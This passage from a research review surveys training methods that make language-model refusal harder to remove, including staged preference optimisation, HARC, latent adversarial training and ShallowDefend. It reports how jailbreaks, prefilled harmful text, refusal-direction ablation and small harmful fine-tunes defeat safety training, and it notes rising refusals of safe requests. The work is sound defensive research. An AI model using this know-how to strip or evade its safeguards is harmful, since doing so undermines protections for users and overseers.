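Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of training instead of the examples. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to make the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one, and limits how far the model moves from a fixed reference model.

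Their method, Staged-Competence, trains a model in three stages, starting with easy pairs and moving on to harder ones. A pair is easy if the untrained model's answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference. The researchers trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that others had already modified to stop refusing, so nearly all of the models' safety behaviour had to come from the new training.

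They measured depth by how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This suppression, averaged over positions 20 to 100 and the three models, was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard preference training and about 8,100 times less likely with Staged-Competence.

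The method suppresses both earlier and later tokens more strongly. Total suppression over the answer rose about threefold, and suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7-fold, so the later tokens' share of the total did not grow. One likely reason is that each new stage measures movement from the latest model, which allows the model to end up further from where it began. The suppression figures also come from answers similar to the ones in training, and a model can make one harmful wording unlikely without refusing.

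The behavioural evidence is better. When an answer already began with harmful text, the method reduced harmful completions from 42% with standard training to 29% in Llama 3 8B, from 60% to 24% in Qwen3 8B and from 34% to 15% in Yi 1.5 9B. Like recovery training, it targets how far refusal extends into the answer. Kumar and colleagues measured depth only from output probabilities, which can't show how many directions or blocks the trained models use to refuse.

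### Training harm and refusal together

*HARC* addresses the gap between recognising harm and refusing. Its training method raises both signals on harmful requests. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the activation at a post-instruction token and the refusal direction. On a harmful request, the loss is

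$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The loss on harmful requests reaches zero once both similarities are at least $m$, a margin the researchers choose. On harmless requests, a corresponding loss penalises positive values of either similarity. The method applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 answer tokens, using directions extracted from answers. Two further terms train the model to write refusals of harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the originals.

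The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak and the refusal rate on the safe requests in XSTest. The middle row gives the results for a model trained on the same data with an ordinary loss on example answers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: jailbreaks succeed | Safe requests refused | Qwen2.5 7B: jailbreaks succeed | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
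| Example answers only | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Training with HARC stops more jailbreaks than training on the example answers and leads to far fewer refusals of safe requests. Some of that advantage may come from the term that protects harmless answers, which the ordinary loss doesn't include. Training only on prompt positions or only on answer positions reduced jailbreaks about as much as training on both, but training on both led to the fewest refusals of safe requests.

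The researchers describe the method as coupling harm and refusal, but no term in the loss makes one signal depend on the other. A model could reach zero loss by using the words of the request to compute each signal independently. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. Removing the harmfulness direction would better test whether refusal now depends on recognised harm.

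The method also needs an existing harm signal to strengthen. Jailbreaks that disguise a request as a coding task produce little of this signal in Llama, and the method lowered their success rate there only from 35.0% to 29.0%.

HARC mainly aims to make refusal use more of what the model recognises about harm. It also trains on answer tokens to extend refusal further into the answer. It works within a narrow subspace and at most four layers at a time, mostly late ones (25 to 28 in Llama), and doesn't aim to involve more directions or more of the network. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid it, which the researchers attribute to how little of the model the method changes.

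### Spreading refusal over more directions

If removing one direction can stop most refusals, training might make refusal more robust by spreading it over several directions. Latent adversarial training seemed a plausible way to do this. It disturbs a model's internal activations during training, so the model has to learn to behave safely despite the disturbance.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested the idea in Llama 2 7B. They compared the ordinary chat model with one trained under disturbances to its input embeddings and another trained under disturbances at layer 4. For each model, they took the differences between activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in those differences. They then ablated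 each model's own difference-in-means direction and tested the model on 520 requests.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Variation along the main direction | Along the two main directions | Requests still refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49% | 54% | 20% |
| Disturbed input embeddings | 44% | 49% | 38% |
| Disturbed layer 4 | 54% | 74% | 17% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the variation in fewer directions, the opposite of its intended effect. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it also made the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction. The evidence for this is weak, because the 95% intervals for 17% and 20% overlap. The advantage of disturbing the input embeddings is much clearer. The decomposition uses harmful and harmless requests, so the concentrated variation may represent harm as well as refusal.

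More targeted training has done better. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes a method that trains a model to refuse while simulating the loss of its refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this method cut the success rate of ablation in Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. The trained models also refused at most 0.1% of the questions in MMLU, so they had not learned to refuse everything. However, this resistance doesn't show that refusal now uses many directions, since the model might have moved it to a different single direction.

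If refusal is concentrated because the training examples open with the same words, as Labunets proposes, varied openings should spread it over more directions. Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank of a matrix, which is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. It is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction, and 3 when three directions share it equally. In experiments based on OLMo-2 1B, varied refusal openings could raise the stable rank of both the training gradients and the resulting changes in activations, and made refusals harder to remove by ablation.

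The results from Llama 2 fit this account. The shares in the table imply stable ranks of about 2.0 for the ordinary model, 2.3 with disturbed embeddings and 1.9 with a disturbed layer 4. The model with the highest rank kept the most refusals. But these are only three models, and the ranks come from differences between prompts, not from the changes that training caused.

Labunets's explanation may also connect two senses of "superficial", since stock openings could be one reason why refusal both affects few output tokens and depends on few directions. It is an open question whether varied openings would help a model refuse later in its answer or only give it more ways to start a refusal, without linking refusal more closely to harm.

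Across recent open models there is no uniform trend, and Young found that newer releases vary in how easily refusal is removed.

### Making the early decision explicit

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, take the opposite approach. They accept that the first tokens largely determine an answer, and train the model to use them to make an explicit decision. At each turn of a conversation, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. In one version, the training reward depends only on whether the last decision is right, which the researchers can judge because they know which conversations are harmful.

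This version raised the average share of safe replies across five benchmarks of harmful conversations from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3 8B. It also made the models refuse more of the safe requests in XSTest, with refusals rising from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen.

Ma and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models under the same instructions. The models diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and progressively less during the reply. Changing the written decision could make the reply safer or less safe. Even in the untrained model, forcing a decision to refuse always produced a safe reply. The reply therefore still depends on a short stretch of early text, but after training that text includes an assessment of the request instead of a stock phrase.

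The assessment's contribution is less clear. Training Llama without the decision line reduced safety on every benchmark. Training it without the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the model refuse more safe requests. The assessment therefore seems to help the model distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, while the decision determines what it does. The study doesn't examine refusal directions or which parts of the network produce the decision. One could test how much the decision relies on the stated harm by replacing the assessment of a harmful request with one that describes it as harmless, then letting the model write its own decision.
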